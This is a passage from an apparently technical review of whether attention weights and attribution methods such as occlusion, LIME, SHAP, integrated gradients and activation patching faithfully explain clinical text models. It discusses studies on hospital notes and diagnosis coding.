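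The adversarial model came from the remaining test. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained one network $a$ to copy the predictions of the original network $b$ across a whole dataset while keeping its attention weights different:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda \, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b).$$

KL is another measure of the difference between two sets of weights, and $\lambda$ sets how much that difference counts. On full reviews, one such network's weights had an average JSD of 0.41 from the originals, but its predictions differed by only 0.014 and it was just as accurate. So even a trained network can produce very different weights and still make nearly the same predictions. But pushing the weights further apart usually changed the predictions more, and Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the search on separate texts had considerably exaggerated how easy attention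 is to manipulate.

The reply shows that learned weights contain information about which words matter for the task, which the adversarial weights mostly lack (one of the two hospital tasks was an exception). But this doesn't establish that the learned weights are faithful. A dictionary of emotional words might help the simple model just as much without revealing anything about how the recurrent network works. The adversarial network doesn't settle whether the learned weights are faithful either, because it is a different model, and its weights might describe it accurately.

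In the three-word example, the weights 0.478, 0 and 0.522 would have given the same risk, but the model actually put a weight of 0.2 on "intubated" and multiplied it by the word's score of 2.0, so the word supplied 0.40 of the logit. Seeing the weights without the scores misleads the reader. The objections about size, direction and mixing therefore seem more damaging to attention maps than the existence of alternative weights, even though the shift from "waste" to "was" is a better demonstration.

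Whether one of several possible explanations is enough depends on what it is used for. A clinical coder can use any passage that adequately supports the code, but a doctor who asks whether the model would still have predicted death without the word "intubated" needs an answer about that word. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), on models that predict which laws apply to a court case, invokes the argument that attention provides one possible explanation, not the only one. It then checks how predictions change without the most attended sentences, which is needed because the argument alone cannot show that those sentences mattered.

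### Transformers in 2025 and 2026

The 2019 experiments mostly used encoder models for classification, as *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) points out. Newer work covers transformers, including models that generate text.

Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, compared several kinds of score on BERT classifiers. One used only the attention weights from BERT's summary token, the position from which it makes its prediction, to each word. Another multiplied those weights by the gradient of the output with respect to them, keeping only positive gradients. They compared both with SHAP, whose averages over combinations of words estimate what are called Shapley values. Their measure of comprehensiveness is the average fall in the model's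 output after masking the words that a method ranks highest, so higher is better:

| Method | Review sentences | Full reviews | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.070 | 0.039 | 0.020 |
| Attention only | 0.134 | 0.133 | 0.087 |
| Attention × gradient | 0.227 | 0.236 | 0.144 |
| SHAP | 0.219 | 0.178 | 0.163 |

Attention alone did much better than random scores on all three datasets but much worse than SHAP. Eggen and colleagues closed most of the gap by adding the gradient, and on full reviews the combined score did better than SHAP, which has to rely on sampling for long texts. In a few sentences, they also looked for pairs of words that jointly affected the output. Raw attention between the two words correlated only weakly and inconsistently with that effect. The comparison with SHAP may slightly favor it, because SHAP and the test both work by masking words. Eggen and colleagues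 argue that such tests measure influence on the output, whereas attention weights describe how information moves between tokens.

Removal tests on generative models gave similar results. Cunningham and Muça Cirone ranked tokens in four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, set the vectors of the top-ranked or bottom-ranked tokens to zero, and measured how much worse the models became at predicting text. Ranking by raw attention identified the important tokens least well. Including the length of each vector helped, and including its direction helped most. They excluded the sinks from this comparison because deleting them does disproportionate damage and would have made attention look even worse.

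Attention weights can explain predictions better after some processing, even without gradients. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (Lan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) scores each input token by how consistently it receives the largest attention weights from layer to layer. The paper reports faithfulness comparable to more complex methods, with 22% less graphics memory and 30% less delay. A hospital system that has to explain predictions on thousands of long notes might reasonably choose a score like this for its speed, after checking it on its own model and notes.

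## How are candidate triggers ranked by changing the input or the model's internal state?

Deleting "Vancomycin started" from a note and rerunning the model measured how that phrase affected the predicted risk, without anyone having to interpret an attention weight. Repeating this for each candidate trigger, meaning each recorded event or phrase that might have caused the prediction, gives a ranking of all the triggers in the note. Most popular attribution methods do roughly this or estimate the result of doing it. They differ in what they remove, what they replace it with and how much they remove at once, and these choices can reverse a ranking.

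### Deleting one phrase at a time

Occlusion removes one phrase, or overwrites it with a neutral token, and records how far the output falls:

$$A_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i}),$$

where $f(x)$ is the model's output for the full note and $x_{\setminus i}$ is the note without phrase $i$. A note of $T$ tokens needs $T + 1$ runs of the model. For the average discharge summary in the data of Mullenbach and colleagues that means about 1,486 runs, and far fewer if one deletes whole phrases or sentences.

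Occlusion intervenes on the model's input by removing a phrase and measuring how much the score changes. It typically fails when a note contains the same information twice. Suppose a model gives a score of 0.9 if a note contains "septic shock", "norepinephrine" (a drug that raises dangerously low blood pressure), or both, and 0.1 if it contains neither. When a note contains both, removing either phrase leaves the score at 0.9 because the other is still there. Occlusion therefore assigns each phrase an importance of zero, as it would any irrelevant word, although together they raise the score by 0.8.

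Both zeros are correct, because deleting either phrase made no difference while the other was present. They don't show that the model ignores either phrase. Such zeros are likely to be common, because clinical notes often repeat information. Deleting phrases in pairs would reveal this redundancy, but testing every pair of tokens in an average summary would take about 1.1 million runs. It would also miss a diagnosis that the note mentions three times, because one mention would always remain.

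### Deleting many words at random

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which works with any classifier. For text, it makes many copies of the note, each with a random set of words missing, and runs the model on every copy. It then fits a linear formula that predicts the model's output from the words that remain:

$$\min_{w} \ \sum_{z} \pi(z) \Big( f(z) - w_0 - \sum_i w_i z_i \Big)^2.$$

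Here $z_i$ is 1 if copy $z$ keeps word $i$ and 0 if not, and $\pi(z)$ gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. The coefficient $w_i$ is the attribution of word $i$. LIME actually deletes words, but it summarises the results with an approximation.

Its scores for the two redundant phrases depend on the weighting $\pi$, and no fact about the model determines which weighting is right. If all four versions of the note (both phrases, either one, neither) count equally, each phrase gets 0.4. If every deletion halves a copy's weight, each gets 0.27. The more the fit favours copies close to the original, the closer both scores come to zero, which is the score occlusion gives them.

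LIME requires running the model on many altered copies of each text. With fewer copies, two runs on the same note can produce noticeably different rankings, because each run draws different random deletions. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 copies per text to stabilise the scores.

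In *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on 467 MIMIC-IV discharge summaries of patients with kidney stones to predict whether a stay was longer than the median. They then tested LIME's word rankings on 20 summaries. Deleting the one or two highest-ranked words typically cut the model's confidence sharply, but after the third or fourth word, further deletions changed it little. The lower part of a LIME ranking is therefore much less trustworthy than the top.

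The words that most often reached LIME's top ten included "no", "and" and underscores. Miok and colleagues count these as uninformative, but that is a judgement about plausibility. The ranking may still have been faithful, because a model could have learned to use "no", which reverses the meaning of whatever follows it, or the underscores, which mark where identifying details were removed from MIMIC notes.

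Their last demonstration is harder to dismiss. They invented a short note about a woman with chest pain and used LIME to make 500 copies with words removed. The model predicted a long stay with probability above 0.75 for 86 of them, including one that ended "Labs: CK-. : for nitroglycerin." Nobody writes notes like that and the model saw none in training, so its output on them may have little to do with how it processes a complete note. The objection also applies to occlusion, but less strongly, because removing one phrase leaves most of the note intact.

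As a remedy, a language model can fill each gap with plausible text. Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues considered a version of LIME that does this but left it out because of the computation it required. Filling the gaps also changes what the score measures, because the original words are then compared with their replacements rather than with a gap.

### Averaging over every combination

A Shapley value is a phrase's average effect over all the orders in which one could add the phrases to an empty note. With $n$ phrases in a set $N$, and $v(S)$ for the model's output when only the phrases in $S$ are present, the value of phrase $i$ is

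$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|! \, (n - |S| - 1)!}{n!} \, \big( v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big).$$

In the redundancy example, the two phrases can be added in two orders. If "septic shock" comes first, it raises the score from 0.1 to 0.9, a gain of 0.8. If it comes after "norepinephrine", the gain is 0. The average is 0.4, and "norepinephrine" gets 0.4 by the same reasoning. The two values add up to 0.8, the full difference in score between this note and one with neither phrase, and this property is called completeness.

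*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which introduced SHAP, proves that only Shapley values combine this property with two others: an absent feature gets a score of zero, and a feature's score doesn't fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more. All three properties are reasonable, but none requires a score to match the effect of any particular edit, and no deletion in the example changes the output by 0.4.

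With 20 phrases there are 1,048,576 subsets to run, and *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that the exact computation is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast for every model. In practice, SHAP software estimates the values. Its general-purpose version, Kernel SHAP, solves the same kind of regression as LIME but with fixed weights,

$$\pi(z) = \frac{n - 1}{\binom{n}{|z|} \, |z| \, (n - |z|)},$$

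where $|z|$ is the number of phrases that a copy keeps. These weights make the coefficients equal the Shapley values if the regression includes every subset, and approximate them if it includes a sample.

All this leaves open what the model should receive in place of a missing feature. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, give the two usual choices:

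$$v_{\text{obs}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[ f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \mid X_S = x_S \big], \qquad v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[ f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \big].$$

The observational version averages over records that share the features in $S$, so the feature combinations stay realistic. The interventional version takes the remaining features from records chosen regardless of $S$.

The choice can decide whether a phrase gets any credit. Take a model that reads only "septic shock", and suppose that the two phrases appear together in 10% of notes and never apart. The average score is then 0.18. The interventional version gives "septic shock" 0.72 and "norepinephrine" 0. The observational version gives each of them 0.36, because a note with the drug always has the diagnosis too, and so the drug gets half the credit from a model that never looks at it. For ranking what drove the model's output, the interventional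 version is the better choice, even though it has to run the model on odd combinations such as a healthy patient on norepinephrine. (The original SHAP paper assumed independent features when estimating the values, and under that assumption the two versions coincide.)

### Using slopes instead of deletions

Gradient methods never edit the note. Input times gradient multiplies each number in a word's vector by the slope of the output with respect to that number, and adds up the products:

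$$R_i = \sum_{k=1}^{d} x_{i,k} \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{i,k}}.$$

Scoring every word takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, however long the note is. Each score is the product of the word's vector and the gradient of the model's output with respect to that vector. It estimates how much the output would change if the vector shrank to zero, assuming the gradient stays constant as the vector shrinks.

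That assumption fails when the output has levelled off. Let $a$ and $b$ run from 0 (phrase absent) to 1 (phrase present) for "septic shock" and "norepinephrine". The formula $f = 0.1 + 0.8(a + b - ab)$ reproduces the scores in the redundancy example. Its slope in $a$ is $0.8(1 - b)$, which is zero when "norepinephrine" is present. By symmetry, its slope in $b$ is zero when "septic shock" is present. When both phrases are present, input times gradient therefore gives each a score of zero, as occlusion does.

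*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced integrated gradients to deal with such cases. The method averages the slopes along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, dt.$$

If $a$ and $b$ rise together from 0 to 1, the slope falls steadily from 0.8 to 0, so each phrase gets the average, 0.4. The scores again add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output. The software usually approximates the integral with a few dozen to a few hundred gradient computations. The points along the line are blends of word vectors and zeros that don't correspond to any text, so integrated gradients has a problem similar to the one with broken notes.

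The baseline is also a choice. For text, the 2017 paper suggests the zero vector, which is convenient but has no meaning in English. The effect of the choice is easier to see with a numeric measurement. Suppose a linear model adds 0.02 to its risk score for every heartbeat per minute, and the patient's heart rate is 55. Against a baseline of 0, the heart rate contributes +1.1, and against a typical rate of 80, it contributes −0.5. Both are right, but only the second would make sense to a doctor, because a heart rate of 0 is not a useful comparison for a living patient. An attribution is therefore hard to interpret without knowing its baseline. Occlusion's neutral token and SHAP's background records are baselines as well, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* treats most attributions as relative to a chosen reference distribution.

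### What one number per phrase cannot settle

The model in which either phrase is enough has two relatives. In one, each phrase adds 0.4 on its own. In the other, the score reaches 0.9 only if both phrases are present. All three give 0.9 to the full note and 0.1 to a note with neither phrase. The methods would give each phrase these scores:

| | Either phrase is enough | Each phrase adds half | Both phrases are needed |
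|---|---|---|---|
| Output after deleting one phrase | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Occlusion | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Input × gradient | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| LIME, if each deletion halves a copy's weight | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Shapley value | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

(Input times gradient equals occlusion here because these formulas are linear in each phrase taken separately. In a real network the two can differ widely.)

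A doctor can't tell from a Shapley value of 0.4 for "norepinephrine" whether the prediction would stay the same without that word. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that this problem extends to every method that is complete and linear, where linear means that the attributions for the sum of two models are the sums of their attributions. SHAP and integrated gradients both qualify. For moderately rich classes of models, which include neural networks, such methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves, for example whether it relies on a spurious feature. They don't necessarily fail on every model. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out, which here means deleting "norepinephrine", then "septic shock", then both.

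Günther and colleagues used a broader test, in which an explanation is informative if it narrows down the possible models more than the prediction alone does. They measure this by how flexible the set of remaining candidate models is. By that standard, SHAP is uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth, and gradients are uninformative about differentiable functions in general. Both become informative if the model is known to be simple enough, such as a shallow tree or a function with small slopes and little curvature. Gradients also become informative if the explanation is known to hold throughout a neighbourhood of the input. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proves that counterfactual explanations, which present a changed input that would have received a different decision, are also uninformative without some guarantee of stability.

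These results concern what an explanation reveals about the model as a whole. The result of an individual deletion still holds for the note it was made in, and that may be all a doctor reviewing one patient needs.

*Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* responds to this kind of criticism in general. It calls the attitude "explainability perfectionism" and argues for using imperfect methods wherever they do more good than harm. Its main evidence is that SHAP values recover the coefficients of linear models and the curves of additive ones. This is true and matches the middle column of the table, where all five methods give 0.4. But linear and additive models are simple cases that the theorems don't rule out, and a transformer reading a discharge summary is neither linear nor additive.

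The essay also reports that different methods usually gave its author a coherent picture of a model. Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues found much less agreement when they ran five methods on a transformer that sorts medical abstracts by disease area. For each pair of methods, they divided the number of tokens shared by the two top-20 lists by the number that appeared in either list. The average was 0.27, which means eight or nine shared tokens if each list has 20 different ones. All five lists for an abstract about melanoma included "metastatic", but no token appeared in all five for an abstract from the vague category of general conditions. The comparison used only five research abstracts, one per category, and no clinical notes, so the exact figure means little.

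Two methods can disagree without either being faulty, as occlusion and Shapley values do in the table because they measure different things. Agreement doesn't prove much either, since Shapley values and integrated gradients match perfectly there but neither answers the doctor's question. To find out which method is wrong, researchers need a model in which they planted the true cause of the predictions themselves.

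Some teams merge the methods instead. In *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience*, Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues (2026) applied six attribution methods to the last layer of a language model that diagnoses Alzheimer's disease. They reported high variability between the methods and trained another network to produce one stable explanation. The training objective included the stability measures they used to evaluate the result, so the improved stability is not surprising. Even a stable blend of scores is hard to interpret when the scores measure different things.

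Rankings can also change when the model is retrained. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of features across a whole dataset can be faithful, stable and complete (meaning that it puts every feature in order) at once. If two features carry nearly the same information, one training run can produce a model that relies mostly on the first, and another run a model that relies mostly on the second. A faithful ranking has to order the two features differently for each model, so it can't be stable.

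Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets and found such instability in 68% of them. They recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties. Reporting a tie would often be right for "septic shock" and "norepinephrine". But a hospital runs one model, and the average doesn't show which of the two phrases that model used.

### Removing a concept

A doctor may want to know how chest pain affects the prediction, not just how the words "chest pain" do. A note can also describe chest pain as "CP", "substernal pressure" or "tightness radiating to the left arm", and deleting one of these leaves the others. The ideal comparison is with the note the same doctor would have written if the same patient had no chest pain. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) points out that nobody ever observes that note, even though the network itself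 is fully observable. The paper instead uses texts that approximate the missing note, and trains a second model to imitate the first on both the original and the altered text.

Removing a symptom from a note, whether by hand or with software, requires deciding whether to also remove what followed from it. Without chest pain, for example, the doctor might never have ordered a troponin test, which detects heart damage. Comparing the original note with a version that keeps the test result isolates the effect of mentioning chest pain, while removing the result as well means the comparison also includes the effect of what followed from the symptom.

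*CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2020) altered the model's internal representation of the text because good counterfactual text was still difficult to generate. Generation has since improved. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) produces counterfactual versions of particular strings by treating a language model as a system of causal equations. Its experiments change the model rather than the prompt, so they show what an altered model would have generated, not what a doctor would have written about a different patient.

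CausaLM continues the training of a language model such as BERT with a detector attached. The detector tries to tell from the model's vectors whether a text contains the concept, while the training pushes the vectors in the opposite direction, so that the detector fails. A second detector can protect a related concept that should survive, which Feder and colleagues call a control concept. The effect of concept $C$ is then the average change in the prediction:

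$$\mathrm{TReATE}_C = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{x} \Big( \hat y\big(\phi(x)\big) - \hat y\big(\phi^{-C}(x)\big) \Big),$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the ordinary representation of text $x$ and $\phi^{-C}(x)$ is the one from which the training has tried to erase $C$.

Jordan and Shetty (2025), in *Quantifying Symptom Causality in Clinical Decision Making*, applied this to chest pain. They used symptom records from the DDXPlus dataset, turned into dialogue, rather than hospital notes. They marked chest pain as present wherever certain keywords appeared and trained BERT on 65,000 examples to forget that concept. They then compared a classifier built on this altered BERT with an ordinary one, across 49 diseases and 15,000 test cases.

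The largest effects were 0.27 for bronchitis, 0.21 for anaemia and 0.13 for PSVT (attacks of very rapid heartbeat). The smallest was 0.0001, for bronchiolitis. For comparison, Jordan and Shetty also subtracted the average prediction for texts without chest pain from the average for texts with it. This difference, which measures only correlation, was about 0.08 for both bronchitis and PSVT. They regard the first set of figures as the more robust causal measure and suggest it could reveal unknown links between symptoms and diseases.

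The figures are too unreliable for that. The average covers all 15,000 cases, including those without chest pain, where erasing the concept should change nothing. Yet the effect for bronchitis is more than three times the plain difference, which suggests that the extra training changed the model in other ways. Jordan and Shetty left out the control concept for simplicity, so the training may also have erased breathlessness or other symptoms that often accompany chest pain.

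It is also unclear whether the model's vectors lost the concept of chest pain at all. The detector's error (its training loss) fell from 0.627 to 0.53, although the procedure was meant to raise it. A better check would be to train a new detector on the altered vectors and see whether it can still find the concept. Jordan and Shetty acknowledge that incomplete removal would weaken their causal claims. Their study usefully demonstrates the procedure, but it doesn't establish how much chest pain affects even their own model's predictions.

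### Copying internal values between runs

Editing the input can show that a phrase matters. Changing the model's activations, the internal values it computes for a particular input, can help locate where in the network the phrase has its effect. The usual experiment, activation interchange, needs two inputs that differ only in the candidate trigger. Researchers run the model on both, copy an activation from the first run into the same place in the second, and measure how much the second run's output changes.

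*CRAFT* applies this to medical vision-language models, so its findings concern images accompanied by text and not long clinical notes. In the paper's example, a chest X-ray clearly shows pneumonia, but the accompanying text says "no cough reported" and the model answers that there is no pneumonia. The clean input has the same image and question without the misleading text. The researchers measured the model's preference for the wrong answer as

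$$\delta = \log p(\text{wrong}) - \log p(\text{right}),$$

and scored each layer $l$ by how far copying its clean activation brought the preference back to normal:

$$S(l) = |\delta_{\text{conflict}} - \delta_{\text{clean}}| - |\delta_{\text{patched}}(l) - \delta_{\text{clean}}|.$$

If $\delta$ is −2 on the clean input and 1 with the misleading sentence, the difference is 3. If copying one layer's activation brings $\delta$ to −1.5, the difference from the clean input falls to 0.5, so that layer scores 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. The score peaked in layers 12 to 17 of Hulu-Med 4B and layers 14 to 20 of InternVL3.5 4B.

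The interchange only located the layers. To change the model's behaviour, the researchers reduced the output of selected attention heads almost to zero. They selected fewer than 1% of the heads, choosing those whose removal weakened the influence of the misleading text without hurting answers to clean inputs. On one set of radiology questions, Hulu-Med 4B followed a misleading sentence placed before the question 44.6% of the time. Suppressing the selected heads lowered this rate to 14.4%, while suppressing the same number of random heads lowered it to 40.8%. When the misleading sentence came immediately before the answer, suppressing the selected heads lowered the rate only from 98.2% to 70.3%, which suggests that much of the sentence's influence must have passed through other parts of the network.

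For each pair of inputs, the search needs one run per layer and then one per head in the promising layers. As with deletion, copying an activation from one run into another can put the network in a state that no real input would produce. Redundancy is also a problem for both methods. Here, if either of two heads can pass on the misleading sentence, restoring only one changes nothing. Copying more at once doesn't necessarily help, since replacing a layer's entire state at every position just reproduces the clean run from that layer on. The result also depends on the pair of inputs. If the clean input said "productive cough" instead of leaving the sentence out, the same procedure might pick out different heads.

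## What have tests of attention in clinical models found?

Most of the texts in the 2019 experiments on attention were short, and many had nothing to do with medicine. Hospital notes are repetitive and far longer, so the results might not have applied to them. Jain and colleagues tested this the same year, with the recurrent networks of the time, and found much the same problems. Later studies compared attention with evidence that annotators had marked in the notes, retrained one model a thousand times, and tried newer networks and other tasks. Some of the results were favorable to attention.

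### Five predictions from hospital notes

Besides the models for readmission and death within a year, Jain and colleagues trained models to recognise 25 acute conditions from MIMIC-III notes. They also predicted complications after hip surgery and after knee surgery, using the records of 7,174 patients at Massachusetts General Hospital. Attention improved the recurrent network's predictions on these tasks too, raising its AUC by 0.08 to 0.13.

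They then compared the attention weights in each note with gradients. They did this for the recurrent encoder and for a much simpler one that processes each word separately. These are the average values of Kendall's $\tau$, with patients who did not have the outcome first and patients who did second:

| Task | Recurrent encoder | Simplest encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 0.37 / 0.38 | 0.65 / 0.64 |
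| Death within a year | 0.33 / 0.35 | 0.76 / 0.76 |
| Knee surgery complications | 0.38 / 0.49 | 0.65 / 0.60 |
| Hip surgery complications | 0.24 / 0.33 | 0.59 / 0.55 |
| 25 acute conditions (overall) | 0.24 | 0.89 |

Attention and gradients rank a random pair of words in the same order 62% of the time when $\tau$ is 0.24, compared with 50% by chance, and about 95% of the time when $\tau$ is 0.89. All the correlations were statistically significant, but even a weak correlation will be significant in notes this long.

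Shuffled and adversarial weights left most predictions nearly unchanged, as they had on other texts. The new test in this study replaced the network's weights with a fixed dictionary. A logistic regression on word counts gives every word $w$ one coefficient $\beta_w$, which measures how strongly the word's presence shifts the odds of the outcome. Jain and colleagues turned the sizes of these coefficients into attention weights:

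$$\alpha_t^{\text{LO}} = \frac{\exp(|\beta_{w_t}|)}{\sum_j \exp(|\beta_{w_j}|)}.$$

These weights ignore context. "Pneumonia" has the same coefficient in "pneumonia confirmed" as in "no sign of pneumonia".

When the team swapped the dictionary weights into networks that had already learned their own, the AUC fell from 0.71 to 0.69 for readmission, from 0.83 to 0.80 for death and from 0.86 to 0.81 for the 25 conditions. It barely changed on the two surgical tasks. Networks that used the dictionary weights from the start of training did about as well as networks that learned their own, even though the two sets of weights often differed considerably. The networks trained with dictionary weights did slightly better on the surgical tasks, but the test data for those tasks contained only 75 complications after hip surgery and 48 after knee surgery, so small differences mean little.

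Jain and colleagues concluded that treating attention weights as explanations of these predictions is unwarranted. The dictionary test supports the slightly narrower conclusion that a network can predict well without its own attention weights, so two equally accurate models could highlight quite different words in the same note. It doesn't show that either map misdescribes its own model. The learned weights also seem to have contained information that the dictionary lacked. For the 25 conditions, the swap reduced the area under the precision-recall curve, a stricter measure when outcomes are rare, from 0.58 to 0.48.

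### Diagnosis codes with marked evidence

Agreement with gradients is an imperfect test because gradients have faults of their own. *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records* (Edin, Borgholt and colleagues, 2024) used a better basis for comparison, MDACE, a set of 302 MIMIC-III cases in which annotators had marked evidence spans for the diagnosis codes. According to Edin and colleagues, most earlier papers on explaining automatic coding used attention weights without comparing them with another method, and none measured faithfulness.

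The model had a transformer encoder with a single attention layer on top. This layer computed separate weights for each code, much like the design of Mullenbach and colleagues. The model was trained ten times from different random starting points and tested on 61 discharge summaries with about 14 codes each.

For plausibility, they measured how well the highest-scoring tokens overlapped with the evidence spans. The F1 score here balances the share of highlighted tokens that lie inside a span against the share of span tokens that the highlighting covers. For faithfulness, they used two measures that involve masking parts of the note. Comprehensiveness, the measure that Eggen and colleagues used, is here the average share of the model's output that disappears when the top-ranked tokens do. Sufficiency is the average share that disappears when only the top-ranked tokens remain:

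$$\text{comp} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K} \frac{\max\big(0,\, f(x) - f(x_{-k})\big)}{f(x)}, \qquad \text{suff} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K} \frac{\max\big(0,\, f(x) - f(x_{+k})\big)}{f(x)}.$$

Here $x_{-k}$ is the note with its $k$ top-ranked tokens masked, $x_{+k}$ is the note with everything else masked, and $K$ is 100. Suppose the model gives a code a probability of 0.90. If masking the top ten tokens lowers the probability to 0.09, it has fallen by 90%. If keeping only those ten lowers it to 0.72, it has fallen by 20%. A faithful ranking should have high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency.

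| Explanation | F1 with evidence spans (%) | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.4 | 0.03 | 0.92 |
| Attention weights | 36.6 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Input × gradient | 31.6 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Attention × (input × gradient) | 41.5 | 0.86 | 0.22 |
| Attention weights, after training on evidence spans | 42.2 | 0.84 | 0.42 |

Attention weights did far better than random scores, so they are not meaningless in this model. Masking the tokens they ranked highest removed most of the model's confidence. But their sufficiency was clearly worse than that of input times gradient, which means they gave too low a rank to many tokens the model needed.

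The fourth row is AttInGrad, a method Edin and colleagues invented after noticing that attention and input-times-gradient often failed on different tokens. It multiplies a token's attention weight by the size of its input-times-gradient vector, so a token scores high only if both are high. AttInGrad beat attention on all three measures.

The last row is for a different model, trained on the annotators' spans as well as the codes. This training pushed the attention weights towards the marked words and raised the weights' F1 by almost six points, but the F1 of input times gradient barely changed, from 31.6 to 32.0. Edin and colleagues suspect that the extra training mainly repaired the attention weights and left the model's underlying logic much as it was. If so, a hospital could pay annotators to make its highlights more convincing without improving the model's logic.

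Attention's sufficiency worsened from 0.29 to 0.42 after the training, but this may not mean that attention became less faithful. The sufficiency of input times gradient worsened too, from 0.17 to 0.26, so perhaps the retrained model relies on more of the text. Edin and colleagues warn against comparing a closely related masking score across models.

### Highlights on empty tokens

Much of the trouble with attention in this model arose because it often ranked special tokens among the most important. The team used this term for tokens that contain no letters or digits: punctuation, line breaks and fragments that the software creates when it splits up text. Special tokens made up 32.2% of all tokens in the test notes but only 5.8% of tokens inside evidence spans.

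The share of the top five places taken by special tokens varied between training runs. In runs where this share was higher, attention and AttInGrad were both less plausible and less comprehensive, with correlations between −0.71 and −0.89. As a result, the F1 of attention had a standard deviation of 5.3 points across the ten runs, compared with 1.2 for input times gradient.

Edin and colleagues suggest that the encoder stores information about the surrounding words at these tokens, where the attention layer collects it. Nothing in the training determines which tokens are used for storage, so they vary from run to run. This fits with what Chauhan and colleagues found, that vectors at full stops can hold the content of a sentence. Storage at these tokens would also explain the poor comprehensiveness, because masking a comma in the input leaves the words whose information the encoder would have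 stored there.

Setting the scores of all special tokens to zero raised the F1 of attention from 36.5 to 40.2, while AttInGrad reached 42.4. A hospital could easily apply this filter, which makes the attention map more readable but can't show which words supplied the information stored at a comma.

The highlights were also better when the model was right. Attention had an F1 of 39.6 for codes that the model predicted correctly and 27.7 for codes that the annotators had assigned but the model missed. In almost half of the missed cases, no token scored high enough to highlight. MDACE has no evidence spans for codes that the model suggests wrongly, because there is no evidence to mark, although these are the suggestions that a human reviewer most needs to catch.

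The deletion methods of the previous section scored lower than attention. Edin and colleagues tried them on only one of the ten trained models, because LIME and Kernel SHAP took around 45 minutes per example on a powerful graphics processor. On that model, attention had an F1 of 38.3, LIME 36.1, occlusion 32.9 and Kernel SHAP 21.5. These figures measure plausibility, so they don't show which method describes the model best. All the results come from one hospital and one architecture, and the annotators did not always mark every mention of a diagnosis, so some highlights that count as errors may be good evidence.

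Developers still publish lists of highlighted phrases as evidence that a model is interpretable. *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness* (2026), which describes a system that learns treatment policies from intensive care records, lists four phrases from nursing notes with their attention weights. The two highest are "worsening hemodynamic instability" at 0.231 and "new onset respiratory distress" at 0.198. The phrases make clinical sense, but the paper presents them as representative examples, and four chosen phrases can't show how often the largest weight in a note fell on something irrelevant, such as a comma.

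### The same model, trained a thousand times

Attention weights can vary by chance between training runs. In *When Attention Fails*, Yadav and Subbian (2025) trained 1,000 versions of a recurrent network with attention that differed only in their random starting values. The networks predicted death and sorted patients into groups by severity, using structured data (many measurements recorded over time) and no text. For the same patient, the attention weights differed substantially between versions and did not consistently concentrate on the same measurements at the same times.

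Yadav and Subbian conclude that attention is unreliable for interpreting models of this kind. But the experiment does not establish that the attention maps are unfaithful, because the thousand networks may have relied on different measurements. Faithful maps should then differ too, as in the instability that Caraker and colleagues described. Testing this would require removing the most heavily weighted measurements from each network's input and seeing whether that network's prediction changed. The result is still a good reason not to read such a map as a fact about the patient, because retraining the model on the same records could produce a different map.

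Kim, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Limitations of Deep Learning Attention Mechanisms in Clinical Research*, also used structured data rather than text. Their four attention models estimated which of 33,065 participants in a Korean health survey had diabetes. All four were very accurate, with AUCs of about 0.95 to 0.98. The team deliberately kept fasting blood glucose, one of the main measurements doctors use to diagnose diabetes, among the roughly 130 variables to see whether it would rank highly by attention. None of the models ranked it in the top six. All four included the amount of walking in their top six, and one included home ownership.

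The team trained each model on ten overlapping portions of the data and compared the resulting weights. For two models, the average correlations between portions were 0.01 and 0.1, so the weights were barely related. The other two models drew each weight from a normal distribution whose mean and spread they learned, and their average correlations were 0.99 and 0.66.

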